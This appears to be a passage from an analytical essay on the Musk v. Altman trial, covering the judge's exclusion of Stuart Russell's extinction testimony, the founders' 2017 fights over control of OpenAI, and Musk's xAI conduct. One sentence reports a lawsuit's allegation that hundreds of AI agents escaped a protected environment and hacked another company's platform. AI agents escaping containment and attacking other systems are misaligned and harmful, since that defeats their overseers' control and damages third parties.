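The opinion about catastrophe failed both tests. Musk's side had confirmed that the probabilities were not Russell's own, and Gonzalez Rogers, quoting an earlier case, wrote that an expert may not act as "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay". Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party uses as evidence that the statement is true. OpenAI could not cross-examine Acemoglu or Hinton by questioning Russell. Gonzalez Rogers also held that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions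 of such probabilities".

If Russell had adopted the numbers as his own, OpenAI would have asked how he calculated them, and he had already testified how hard that was. Musk's lawyers avoided that challenge by attributing the numbers to other people, but this raised the hearsay problem.

The judge was willing to admit some rough estimates. In the same order, she allowed Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, to tell the jury that 50 to 75 percent of the OpenAI nonprofit's value was due to Musk. That figure is very debatable, but Wazzan had calculated it himself from Musk's share of the early funding, the equity proposed for him in 2017, his stake in xAI, and his nonfinancial help. OpenAI said he had cherry-picked these factors. Gonzalez Rogers replied that this was a reason for jurors to give the estimate less weight, not for her to exclude it. Russell could offer no such calculation for the chance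 of extinction.

Her order left unclear whether she had barred Russell only from quoting odds or from mentioning catastrophe at all. The reasons she gave were almost entirely about probabilities, but the opinion as he had summarized it contained no number.

### The argument on 30 April

That question came up on the third day of testimony, when Musk's lawyers expected to call Russell. Molo had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event, and OpenAI objected. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo read the March order as banning only numerical estimates of the likelihood of extinction. The judge disagreed and said Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

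Molo had a fair argument, given the reasons in the order. But Gonzalez Rogers had granted OpenAI's motion "as to Dr. Russell's fourth opinion" without limiting it to the numbers, and she was explaining her own ruling.

Molo raised his voice and said it was ironic that OpenAI "says they are about AI safety" while trying to keep the jury from hearing about extinction. "It is a real risk," he said. "I believe that you believe that," the judge answered. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), Molo said that many experts around the world believed it too, and that "we all could die because of AI".

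Judge Gonzalez Rogers then told Musk's lawyers that their client's own conduct was ironic because, despite the risks, he was "creating a company that is in the exact same space", meaning xAI. She also said that people did not want humanity's future placed in "Mr. Musk's hands". The Associated Press report *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the fullest reliable account of her remarks.

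Other reporters heard the second remark a little differently. In NTD's version, she began, "I suspect there are plenty of people who", then said it didn't matter because the court was not going to get into those issues. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* has her speaking of "some people". In both versions she was guessing at what some of the public thought, which is milder than the AP wording and much milder than a finding that Musk could not be trusted. NTD is not the best authority on her exact words, since it got her name wrong and had her accusing Musk of "eviscerating" a company where AP and others heard "creating". But it agrees with TechRadar on this point, and AP only paraphrased the start of the sentence.

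Reporters agree much more closely on the reason the judge gave. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, nor on whether AI had damaged humanity. She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day, but she would not let the lawyers get "sidetracked". NTD also quotes her as conceding, "There are risks, sure."

The jurors heard none of this argument. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, recorded that it began before the jury came in and that Musk walked in partway through. Once the jurors were seated, Musk returned to the witness stand, and Savitt asked him why he had not started another nonprofit since leaving OpenAI. Musk replied that he believed he had already founded one, OpenAI, "but they stole it". The judge sent the jury home early that day, so Russell had to wait until the following week.

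Jurors had already heard about extinction, though, because Musk had told them on his first day of testimony that AI could kill everyone. The March order covered Russell's testimony but not Musk's, so jurors heard the most extreme warning from a businessman with a stake in the case rather than from the computer scientist.

Some campaigners have since tried to bring something like the trial Gonzalez Rogers imagined, though in a state court. In November 2026 lawyers for four nonprofits published the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), drawn up for the San Francisco Superior Court. It opens by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The defendants include both OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, so Musk's side and Altman's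 would be co-defendants.

### Russell's testimony

Russell testified on Monday, 4 May, the first day the public could listen live through the *Musk v. Altman trial* page (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). He was the only expert Musk called to speak about AI itself, and he had about half an hour for his main testimony.

He began with harms to individuals. He said algorithmic discrimination was "much more widespread" than people expect, and that chatbots could reinforce delusions, such as the belief that Vladimir Putin is an alien. He then said computer science students were already having trouble finding work. When he predicted that this would accelerate, OpenAI's side objected that he was speculating, and the judge asked Musk's lawyer to move on. The lawyer asked about jobs again, and the judge upheld another objection.

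Russell then turned to people who use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks. He mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, and the judge struck the remark from the record as outside the scope of his testimony. According to TechYes' *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), a copy of The Verge's live coverage, he had by then used 20 of his 30 minutes and said little that related specifically to OpenAI.

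Ortutay and O'Brien also list misinformation and emotional attachments to chatbots that can lead some users into psychosis. Russell also spoke about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend. Arguments that AI could wipe out humanity usually start from misalignment. So jurors heard about the problem, but Russell could not tell them how severe he thought the consequences might be.

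Russell's testimony about competition was the most useful part to Musk. He said the race to AGI was "winner take all", because the first company to get there would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead over the rest. He also said that pursuing AGI was in tension with keeping it safe, according to PoweredByAI's *Elon Musk's only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026), a reprint of TechCrunch's report. A company that stops for more testing may lose the race to one that doesn't. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) compared this to a report from the research organization RAND that modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if they all slowed down.

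This explains why a well-meaning developer might cut corners, but not why a for-profit one would be worse. Russell wrote that governments as well as companies had strong incentives to pursue AGI, and governments are not trying to please shareholders. A nonprofit determined to beat Google to AGI would face the same pressure. Musk needed to show that the danger came from profit in particular, but his own expert described a race that could endanger people whoever took part.

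On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that Russell had not evaluated the company's corporate structure or its specific safety policies. They had raised the same objection in their motion to exclude him, and the judge had held that it was not a reason to do so. The objection was more effective in front of the jury, because Russell could say that AI companies face pressure to be careless, but not whether OpenAI had been careless or would have behaved differently without investors. Other witnesses had to supply the evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

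Reports of his fee differ. Ortutay and O'Brien put it at $5,000 an hour. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, reposted from The Verge, reports $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours ($160,000 in total) and $1,500 an hour after that. Experts sometimes charge a separate rate for time in court, which might account for the difference, but neither report mentions one. Whatever his fee, he had been giving much the same warnings for years before Musk hired him.

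### Was the ruling fair?

The best defence of the ruling is that Musk's claims were about a charity's assets, so he could win them without proving that extinction was likely. But a juror who believed it was likely might have stopped thinking about trust law and treated the verdict as a vote on whether humanity survives, which is the kind of reasoning Rule 403 exists to prevent.

Gonzalez Rogers was also consistent about keeping out side issues. Several times in the March order she refused to allow a "mini-trial" on one, and some of those rulings hurt OpenAI. Its witnesses could say that they had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over the 2025 recapitalization, but they couldn't say that both had let it go ahead without objecting. They also couldn't tell jurors that a prominent law firm had investigated Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. A proper argument about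 extinction would have needed experts on both sides and could have taken up much of a three-week trial.

The case against the ruling starts with the charity's purpose. Musk said he had given money for the *safe* development of AI, and jurors may find it hard to judge a promise about safety without hearing what the danger is. If a donor paid for a dam to protect a town, a court would probably let the jury hear that the town might flood. Molo's complaint about irony also has some force, because OpenAI's leaders had publicly warned of extinction before its lawyers persuaded the judge that the subject was too frightening for a jury.

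Despite these arguments, Gonzalez Rogers was right to exclude the probabilities, because Russell could not say where they came from and had not adopted them. The wider ban of 30 April is harder to justify. She could have let Russell say, without any numbers, that many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, and told the jury to use this only to understand why the founders cared about safety. Her worry about getting sidetracked was reasonable, but this would have taken a minute or two and would not have turned the case into a trial about AI safety.

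Musk's lawyers also had the founders' own words, a better source than Russell for what the founders had feared. The hearsay rule does not stop a plaintiff from using a defendant's own statements against him, and Altman's old warnings would have shown what he thought at the time, whether or not he was right. It is unclear how far the judge would have let Molo use them after 30 April. Ortutay reported that the judge told the parties not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity during the trial, which sounds broad enough to cover Altman's warnings.

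### Which side did it help?

OpenAI asked for the ruling and got most of the benefit. The ruling kept a respected scientist from telling jurors that the company's product might contribute to human extinction, and OpenAI did not have to explain why its chief executive had once agreed with him.

Musk gained something from the judge's limits too. On 29 April, the lawyers argued over whether his testimony about profit and safety allowed questions about xAI's safety record. Lopatto and Robertson reported that Gonzalez Rogers allowed limited questioning but kept out the safety details of specific products. That spared Musk a close examination of Grok in front of the jury. If she had let his side discuss extinction more freely, she would have found it harder to refuse OpenAI the same freedom, and some frightened jurors might have wondered why Musk was building the same technology.

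The ruling probably did not change the result. The judge made the binding decision, and she already knew about Russell's excluded opinion and had heard Molo's protest. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. That finding depended on what Musk knew and when, and Russell could not have helped him with either.

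## Did the founders split over safety or over control?

OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI, failed, and sued out of resentment, using safety as an excuse. They did not have to argue about how dangerous AI is. Much of what the founders wrote in 2017 and 2018 supports this defence. But their messages also contradict its boldest claim, that Musk never cared about safety, and some are awkward for his co-founders.

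### Savitt's opening statement

"We are here because Mr Musk didn't get his way at OpenAI," Savitt told the jury on 28 April. According to ARY News' *Elon Musk wanted 'keys to kingdom,' OpenAI lawyer says at trial* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, he said Musk had wanted "the keys to the kingdom" and sued only after failing to get them and starting xAI. According to The Next Web's *“They stole a charity.” “He didn’t get his way”*, Savitt also said that Musk had tried in 2017 to take over OpenAI and merge it with Tesla, and that Musk "supported a for-profit, so long as he was in control".

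That last point was the most useful legally. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. If he had been ready to turn it into a company he ran, jurors might doubt that he ever set that condition. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring a year earlier, in March 2025, she pointed to evidence that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself, Law360 reported.

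Savitt went further, saying that Musk "never cared about AI safety" and "only cares about being on top", according to Local News Matters. He also told the jurors that Musk had called OpenAI employees who worked on safety "jackasses". The insult is weak evidence about whether Musk feared AI, because it might show contempt for those people or for their approach.

### Why did the founders think donations would fall short?

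In 2017 OpenAI was training an AI to play Dota 2, a competitive video game, and its researchers found they needed far more computing power than expected. Many of the messages about this come from a collection that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. In June, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI, within a month or two. On 12 July he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000.

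Musk could have paid for the first step by himself. Sutskever estimated that the chips would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year, and Musk was giving about $20 million a year. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought that building AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware, about 75 times what OpenAI received in donations between 2016 and 2020.

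Sutskever defended this reasoning at trial, although he had long since fallen out with Altman and Brockman. He said the donations had brought "reasonable success" but that the consensus was to move forward as a for-profit, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. When the judge asked what more computing power had done for OpenAI, he compared the effect to "the difference between an ant and a cat" and said that "if there's no funding, there is no big computer".

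He had also believed that AGI was close. The most hopeful schedule in his July email had OpenAI getting enough computing power within four years and finding the right algorithm two to four years after that. Some of his forecasts were badly wrong, including that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But his forecasts help explain why the founders, who thought they might be choosing who would run AGI, fought so hard over board seats.

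Musk agreed that OpenAI might have to change. On 13 July, Brockman sent an account of a meeting with Musk to Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who acted as a go-between. He wrote that Musk thought a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". Zilis later worked for Musk, has four children with him, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. A week after Brockman's message, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and called it "maybe another reason to change course". When OpenAI's program beat top players at one-on-one Dota on 11 August, he wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

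These messages show that Musk was willing to consider a for-profit OpenAI in the summer of 2017. They are weaker evidence of what he had in mind when he donated, because he had made most of his donations by then.

### The for-profit that Musk wanted

The founders negotiated for about six weeks, and Zilis said they went through more than 20 versions of the plan. In his opening statement, Savitt showed the jury an email in which she described two of them to Sam Teller, who worked for Musk. One would roll everything into a "B-corp", the founders' term for a public benefit corporation, and the other would set up an ordinary company, a "C-corp", alongside the nonprofit. The email proves only that Musk's office knew of these options. Other evidence better shows what he thought of them.

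Brockman took notes on a call with Musk and Sutskever that September. Musk said they had to work out how to turn the nonprofit into something "essentially philanthropic" that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) pointed out that Musk's lawyers had quoted the philanthropic part of that sentence in a court filing and left out the corporate part. Musk also said on the call that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form".

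Sutskever suggested on the same call that the new company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", presumably meaning existential risk. Musk agreed that this sounded better than an ordinary company with no duty to the mission. Neither man seems to have thought it too dangerous for a company with shareholders to build AGI. A few days later, on 15 September, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

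At trial Musk repeated that he did not object to for-profits as such, only to turning a charity into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too", Bloomberg reported. He also testified that capped investments in a nonprofit's subsidiary could fit a charitable mission unless the caps were so high that profits were in effect unlimited, according to Piedmont Exedra. This position is coherent, and OpenAI's later caps were very high, but it does not describe his own plan well. He testified that he had wanted only a small adjunct to the charity, which is hard to reconcile with the notes of the September call, where the new company sounds like the main organization and the nonprofit like a remnant.

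### How much control did he ask for?

Musk wanted more than half the shares. On 4 September, Zilis texted Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" percent. His co-founders were at times willing to give him that. One proposal would have given Brockman and Sutskever 11 percent each and Musk a bare majority, according to Local News Matters. Another would have given all the founders equal shares, perhaps with more for anyone who invested cash.

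Musk described the board he wanted in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats between them. "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company," he wrote, "but this will change quickly." He expected the board to grow to 12 people, or to 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". With 16 directors, his four appointees would be a quarter of the board.

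Musk gave the jury the same explanation. AP reported that he compared the plan to Tesla, where he said his stake had fallen from a majority to about 15 percent as other shareholders came in. OpenAI replied that he had never offered any assurance that he would give up control of the board. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract limiting it to that period, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

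The September email supports both sides. Musk would have appointed four of the seven directors, so he would have lost his majority as soon as an eighth joined. But he also proposed that nobody could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, which meant any two could keep a newcomer out. His control would therefore have ended quickly only if his own appointees allowed it. Two of the other founders could also block anyone he wanted to add, but the rule gave them no way to outvote him. Musk wrote that he was "super tired" and did not want to overcomplicate things, so he may not have noticed the flaw, which a signed limit on his control would have fixed.

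Musk also wanted to be chief executive. Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to giving Altman the job, but in the end "he said people needed to know he was in charge", Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Brockman is a defendant with a fortune at stake, so jurors had reason to be careful with his memory, but an email of 20 September 2017 supports him on this point. In it, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that he had given this reason for wanting the title, and that he had also said he hated being a chief executive.

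Brockman's account of a meeting in late August has less support. He said Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla, which Brockman took as an attempt to win them over, and that Sutskever had brought Musk a painting of a Tesla in return. According to Brockman, when they told Musk they would not give him full control, he sat in silence for several minutes and then said, "I decline." TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* quotes Brockman as saying that Musk "stormed around the table". Brockman says he expected Musk to hit him, but Musk grabbed the painting and asked when they would be leaving OpenAI. Molo mocked this as a complaint that Musk had been "mean".

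The meeting did not end the talks. Two weeks later Musk told Sutskever he had "a really good feeling about this". In their email of 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had not pushed him on control and had been ready to sweep the question "under the rug" while Altman held firm. They may have refused in August, softened in September and then changed their minds again. Either way, they resisted Musk less steadily than Brockman's testimony suggests.

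Altman told the jury about a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company after his death. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Musk's answer as maybe "control of OpenAI should pass to my children". In a longer version from Bloomberg Government, Musk first says he hasn't "thought about it a ton", which makes the answer sound more like a careless reply than a plan for a dynasty. OpenAI had told the same story in January without quoting any notes from the time, so it rests on the memories of people Musk was suing. Still, the question was reasonable, and a founder who has no answer to it is a problem whatever his intentions.

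### The "AGI dictatorship" email

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They wrote that while considering their final commitment to the deal the day before, they had realized they were making a mistake. They said they had been "careless" about what control would mean for the world because it had seemed "hubristic" to think about success.

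Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but his conduct in the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They said OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one. They wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to "create a structure where you could become a dictator if ...".

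They also explained why the company had to settle this early. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter much more than any individual, and a threat to resign would no longer restrain whoever was in charge. They could not rely on Musk's good intentions either, since he might change his mind as AGI got closer. Their argument assumed only that AGI would give its owner enormous power and that people's intentions can change, so they could make it without thinking Musk was a bad man.

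This makes control a safety question. Sutskever and Brockman were worried about AI that does exactly what its owner wants, when that owner answers to no one, whereas most extinction warnings concern AI that nobody can control. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be as permanent a catastrophe as extinction. The founders had connected the board to safety from the start. In November 2015, Altman told Musk he planned to write into the bylaws that the board would have to consent before the release of any technology that might threaten "the safety of humanity". Under a rule like that, whoever controls the board decides what is too dangerous to release.

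Altman made the same case to the jury. He said the founders had started OpenAI partly because they believed no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Sutskever, who had less to gain from defending OpenAI's leaders, said only that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

Musk's side of this argument has some merit. If a race with Google pushes everyone to cut corners, a single owner with firm control could halt a dangerous project when a board full of investors would not. Shared control prevents a dictator but does not guarantee caution. However, Musk did not make this argument in his reply to the email. Shared control also at least makes it easier to correct a mistake by the person in charge.

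OpenAI's lawyers could use the email against Musk, but the people who wrote it also criticized Altman and themselves. They told Altman they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his "political goals". They admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions.

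### Musk's ultimatum

Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. "This is the final straw." He refused to keep funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to the nonprofit, and told them they could otherwise go and do something on their own. In a second message he said he was not pressing them to accept his earlier terms, because those were "no longer on the table".

Molo told the jury that this was Musk insisting on the nonprofit. Savitt said Musk withdrew his money when he could not get "absolute control". The timing favours Savitt, since Musk had been negotiating for a majority of a for-profit company until that afternoon and went back to the nonprofit only when his partners balked. But Musk did offer to go back to it, and Altman welcomed the idea. Any assurances the founders gave him after that date were therefore about a nonprofit, regardless of what he had wanted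 the week before.

On the stand, Musk said his partners "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously". He thought they really wanted a for-profit in which they had "as much shareholder ownership as possible". He had some grounds for both complaints. OpenAI itself says the founders came close to accepting his terms, and Brockman and Sutskever had just admitted in an email that money was influencing them. Altman testified that he too had objected to how Musk proposed to divide the shares, because it did not reflect the others' work. "I really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya," he said. But in the same email, Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up equity and personal control, and to make themselves "easily firable", if working with Musk required it, refusing only to give him lasting control of AGI.

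The argument over control continued after the for-profit plan ended. According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that by a commitment to the nonprofit, Musk meant two more board seats for himself, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and an agreement that they would not recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. At trial, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Zilis about evidence that the two men never agreed to stay for two years or to the limit on recruiting. Zilis also conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or never to create a for-profit subsidiary, Local News Matters reported.

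This concession was valuable to OpenAI because Zilis was close to Musk and had carried messages between the two sides. Eddy repeatedly confronted her with differences between her answers in court and her earlier sworn testimony, which raises doubts about her evidence. But her relationship with Musk gave her no reason to slant her testimony in OpenAI's favour.

### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept a journal during the negotiations, and Musk's lawyers obtained it before trial. Brockman testified that he had never meant anyone else to read it. It is good evidence partly because he was not trying to persuade anyone when he wrote it.

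Molo first questioned Brockman about money. In August 2017, while considering whether to accept Musk as the "glorious leader," Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Under the proposal he and Sutskever made, his 11 percent share would have been worth that much if the company were worth about $9 billion. Brockman told the jury that a billion dollars was the kind of outcome that would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo noted that he had ended up with about $30 billion and asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the charity. Brockman conceded that he had not, but pointed to the nonprofit's own stake, worth over $150 billion, which he said OpenAI had built since Musk left.

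The entries about the nonprofit were more damaging. On 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not say "we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He could not see them becoming a for-profit without "a very nasty fight", and predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him", and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it to a B-corp without him.

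In her January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers cited the diary entry about a lie alongside an email from two months earlier, in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to "continue with the non-profit structure". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that this was part of her reason for letting the fraud claims go to trial. Musk later dropped those claims, but Molo used the diary at trial to suggest that Brockman and Altman were looking for a way out while assuring Musk of their commitment.

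OpenAI says that, in context, the entries show Brockman and Sutskever deciding whether to accept Musk's terms for a commitment. The company says they declined because they thought it would be deceptive to accept and then create a for-profit anyway. Brockman testified that the line about stealing the nonprofit referred to a plan to remove Musk from the board, which they never carried out. In the same entry, he wrote that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out", and he ranked a well-funded nonprofit as their second choice, after a B-corp with the right control structure.

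The context does help Brockman. He was trying to avoid lying when he wrote that he could not make a promise because it would be a lie, and the sentence about Musk's story was a prediction about something he had not yet done. But OpenAI's claim that "no one ever lied to Elon" means only that nobody told Musk they had accepted his terms when they had not. Brockman could have avoided that lie and still left Musk believing that OpenAI was more committed to the nonprofit than it was. On 31 January 2018, less than three months after the diary entry, he wrote to Musk that to keep the "moral high ground" they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". That is not a promise, and OpenAI had been trying to raise donations in the meantime, but it suggests much more commitment than "cannot say that we are committed".

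Brockman wrote in his diary about a meeting at which Musk said that nobody would donate on the scale they needed and that people would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion total. Musk still encouraged them to try. He said he would accept any donor, even those who only wanted access to him, and would "diminish my own title" to make room for them. To his credit, he doesn't sound here like someone who always had to be seen to be in charge, though giving donors titles would not have threatened his control.

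### The Tesla proposal and Musk's exit

By November 2017 Musk was arguing that OpenAI should become part of Tesla. OpenAI says he offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would then grow exponentially. Zilis testified that a seat on Tesla's board for Altman "was on the table" around then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). The others refused, and Brockman wrote in his diary that they would have preferred a B-corp but would rather stay a nonprofit than join Tesla.

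The proposal is the strongest part of the power-struggle defence. A public benefit corporation at least has a public purpose in its charter, whereas Tesla is an ordinary company with outside shareholders. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected in September, when the founders were discussing whether Tesla should buy a chip company for OpenAI's use, that Tesla's duty to maximize its shareholders' return was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". Musk's lawyers could argue that his for-profit OpenAI would have protected the mission, but it is much harder to argue that a division of a car company would have. The best explanation in Musk's favour is that he thought only Tesla could pay for a serious rival to Google.

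Musk was certainly arguing this by the new year. The founders had considered raising money by selling a new cryptocurrency, known as an initial coin offering. OpenAI says Musk first approved of this and then turned against it. On 31 January 2018, he wrote that the offering would make OpenAI lose its credibility, and that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI summarizes this email as a warning that OpenAI would fail unless it merged with Tesla, which is more than he wrote in it. He named two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". Expanding OpenAI would require much larger donations and a stronger board. He may well have pressed for the merger in other conversations, as OpenAI says he did.

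Musk left the board three weeks later. According to OpenAI, he told staff at a farewell meeting to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant alongside Google at "0%. Not 1%", and said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Zilis called all this a "weird halfway breakup", in which the other founders accepted the nonprofit for the time being but remained interested in a for-profit. Altman testified that he felt Musk had "abandoned us" and that Musk's departure raised doubts about funding. He also said it boosted morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" style, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*.

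The founders split over who would be in charge. They agreed that AGI was dangerous, that they should build it anyway, and that they would need a great deal of money. Nobody in these messages is overruled after proposing a slower or more careful way to build AI.

### Can someone want control and still care about safety?

Savitt told the jury that Musk wanted control and did not care about safety, but wanting control does not show indifference to safety. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, and who trusts his own judgment above other people's, has a strong reason to want control. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that were not obvious to others. Musk was "obsessed" with the idea of Hassabis and Google dominating AI, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. A man with those beliefs might have thought it reckless to hand OpenAI to a committee.

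This explanation works better for the board seats than for the shares. When Brockman asked Zilis about the plan in September 2017, they discussed an arrangement in which "all the power rests with the board", and one of them asked what power a given percentage of shares would bring. If shares brought very little power, Musk did not need 50 to 60 percent of the company to keep AGI safe. Musk said his equity should reflect that he was OpenAI's biggest backer, which is a normal thing for an investor to want. According to OpenAI, he also said he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. These reasons have little to do with AI safety, though he could have held them and still cared about it.

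Two emails in OpenAI's own evidence, both written years before anyone was preparing for a trial, cast doubt on the claim that Musk never cared about safety. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Musk was worried about an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI must work harder on safety and control, and not settle for the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other labs. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. Brockman wanted Musk's support and may have been telling him what he liked to hear, but the fig leaf remark makes sense only if Musk had complained that other labs did not take safety seriously.

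The other founders' motives were just as mixed. They had a serious argument against one-man control, but shared control also left them with more power and more valuable shares. Altman wanted to be chief executive himself. Brockman and Sutskever objected to a possible dictator only after they had been willing to give Musk a majority of the shares, which suggests that the objection had not always been a firm principle, though it may have been sincere when they wrote it down.

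Documents like these are good evidence of what people asked for and refused, but much weaker evidence of which motive mattered most, which the writers themselves may not have known. The selection is also a problem, because OpenAI published its emails to win an argument, with some passages blacked out, and Musk's lawyers picked the most damaging lines from the diary. Some of the most striking claims, such as the one about Musk's children, come from conversations that people described years later. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no decisive piece of evidence. Gonzalez Rogers told the court that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

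A juror who believed Savitt about Musk's motives could still have ruled for Musk. A donor can be jealous, domineering and eager to hurt a competitor, and still be right that a charity misused his gift. Even if Musk would have accepted a for-profit under his own control, that doesn't mean he agreed to one without him. The history of 2017 hurt his case mainly by making it harder to believe that he had donated on the firm condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit.

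## Did Musk's own conduct weaken his safety argument?

Musk had told the jury that people who want to make money from AI can't be trusted to build it safely, but his own company, xAI, was trying to make money from it. OpenAI's lawyers spent much of 29 and 30 April on this contradiction, and later called an employee who remembered Musk insulting him for raising a safety concern. According to Reuters' *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot* (2026), OpenAI argued that Musk had not made safety a priority while he was there and had sued to help xAI.

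### A for-profit company that wants to build AGI

Savitt asked Musk on 29 April whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, and Musk said it "creates some safety risk". Savitt asked whether this applied to xAI, and Musk said yes, Bloomberg reported. This was much weaker than his earlier claim that only keeping profit-seekers away from AI would stop it from "killing us all". The weaker claim is easier to believe, but it helped him less, because a company can manage "some" risk, and OpenAI could say that it had.

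Musk also described xAI as one of several companies working towards AGI, though probably not the first that would get there. He said Tesla wasn't working on AGI. Savitt then produced a 2026 post in which Musk had written that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI, and Musk replied that he had meant in the long term, according to Lopatto and Robertson.

The next day he conceded that xAI had not open-sourced its most current models, Piedmont Exedra reported. That was arguably worse for him than the admission about profit, because open source was one of the two conditions he said he had placed on his gifts to OpenAI, and his own company was not meeting it.

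Musk again replied that he objected only to turning a charity into a business. He told Savitt that he had already created one nonprofit to pursue AGI and asked, "Why would I create another one?" Piedmont Exedra called this his best moment under cross-examination.

That answer is good on the question of charity, because xAI did not raise its money as charitable donations and so breaks no promise to donors by seeking a profit. But it is a poor defense of the safety argument. If only a nonprofit can be a safe AI developer, losing the first one is a reason to start a second, and Musk started a company instead.

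Another of Musk's remarks may be closer to what he believes: "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe." The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* quotes the line from The Ringer. The remark implies that safety depends on who is in charge, which fits his 2017 bid for control but doesn't help a lawsuit about corporate structure.

### The "safety card"

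Musk's puzzled reply to Savitt's question about OpenAI's "safety card" became one of the best-known moments of the trial. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) listed it among the times he seemed disingenuous, because his own company issues such cards.

That is a little unfair, because Savitt used neither of the usual names, "system card" and "model card". Companies normally publish these reports when they release a model. xAI publishes them too, though not always on time. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish the model's card until August. That card covers how well the model resists misuse, whether it tends to deceive people, and how much it could help someone build a weapon.

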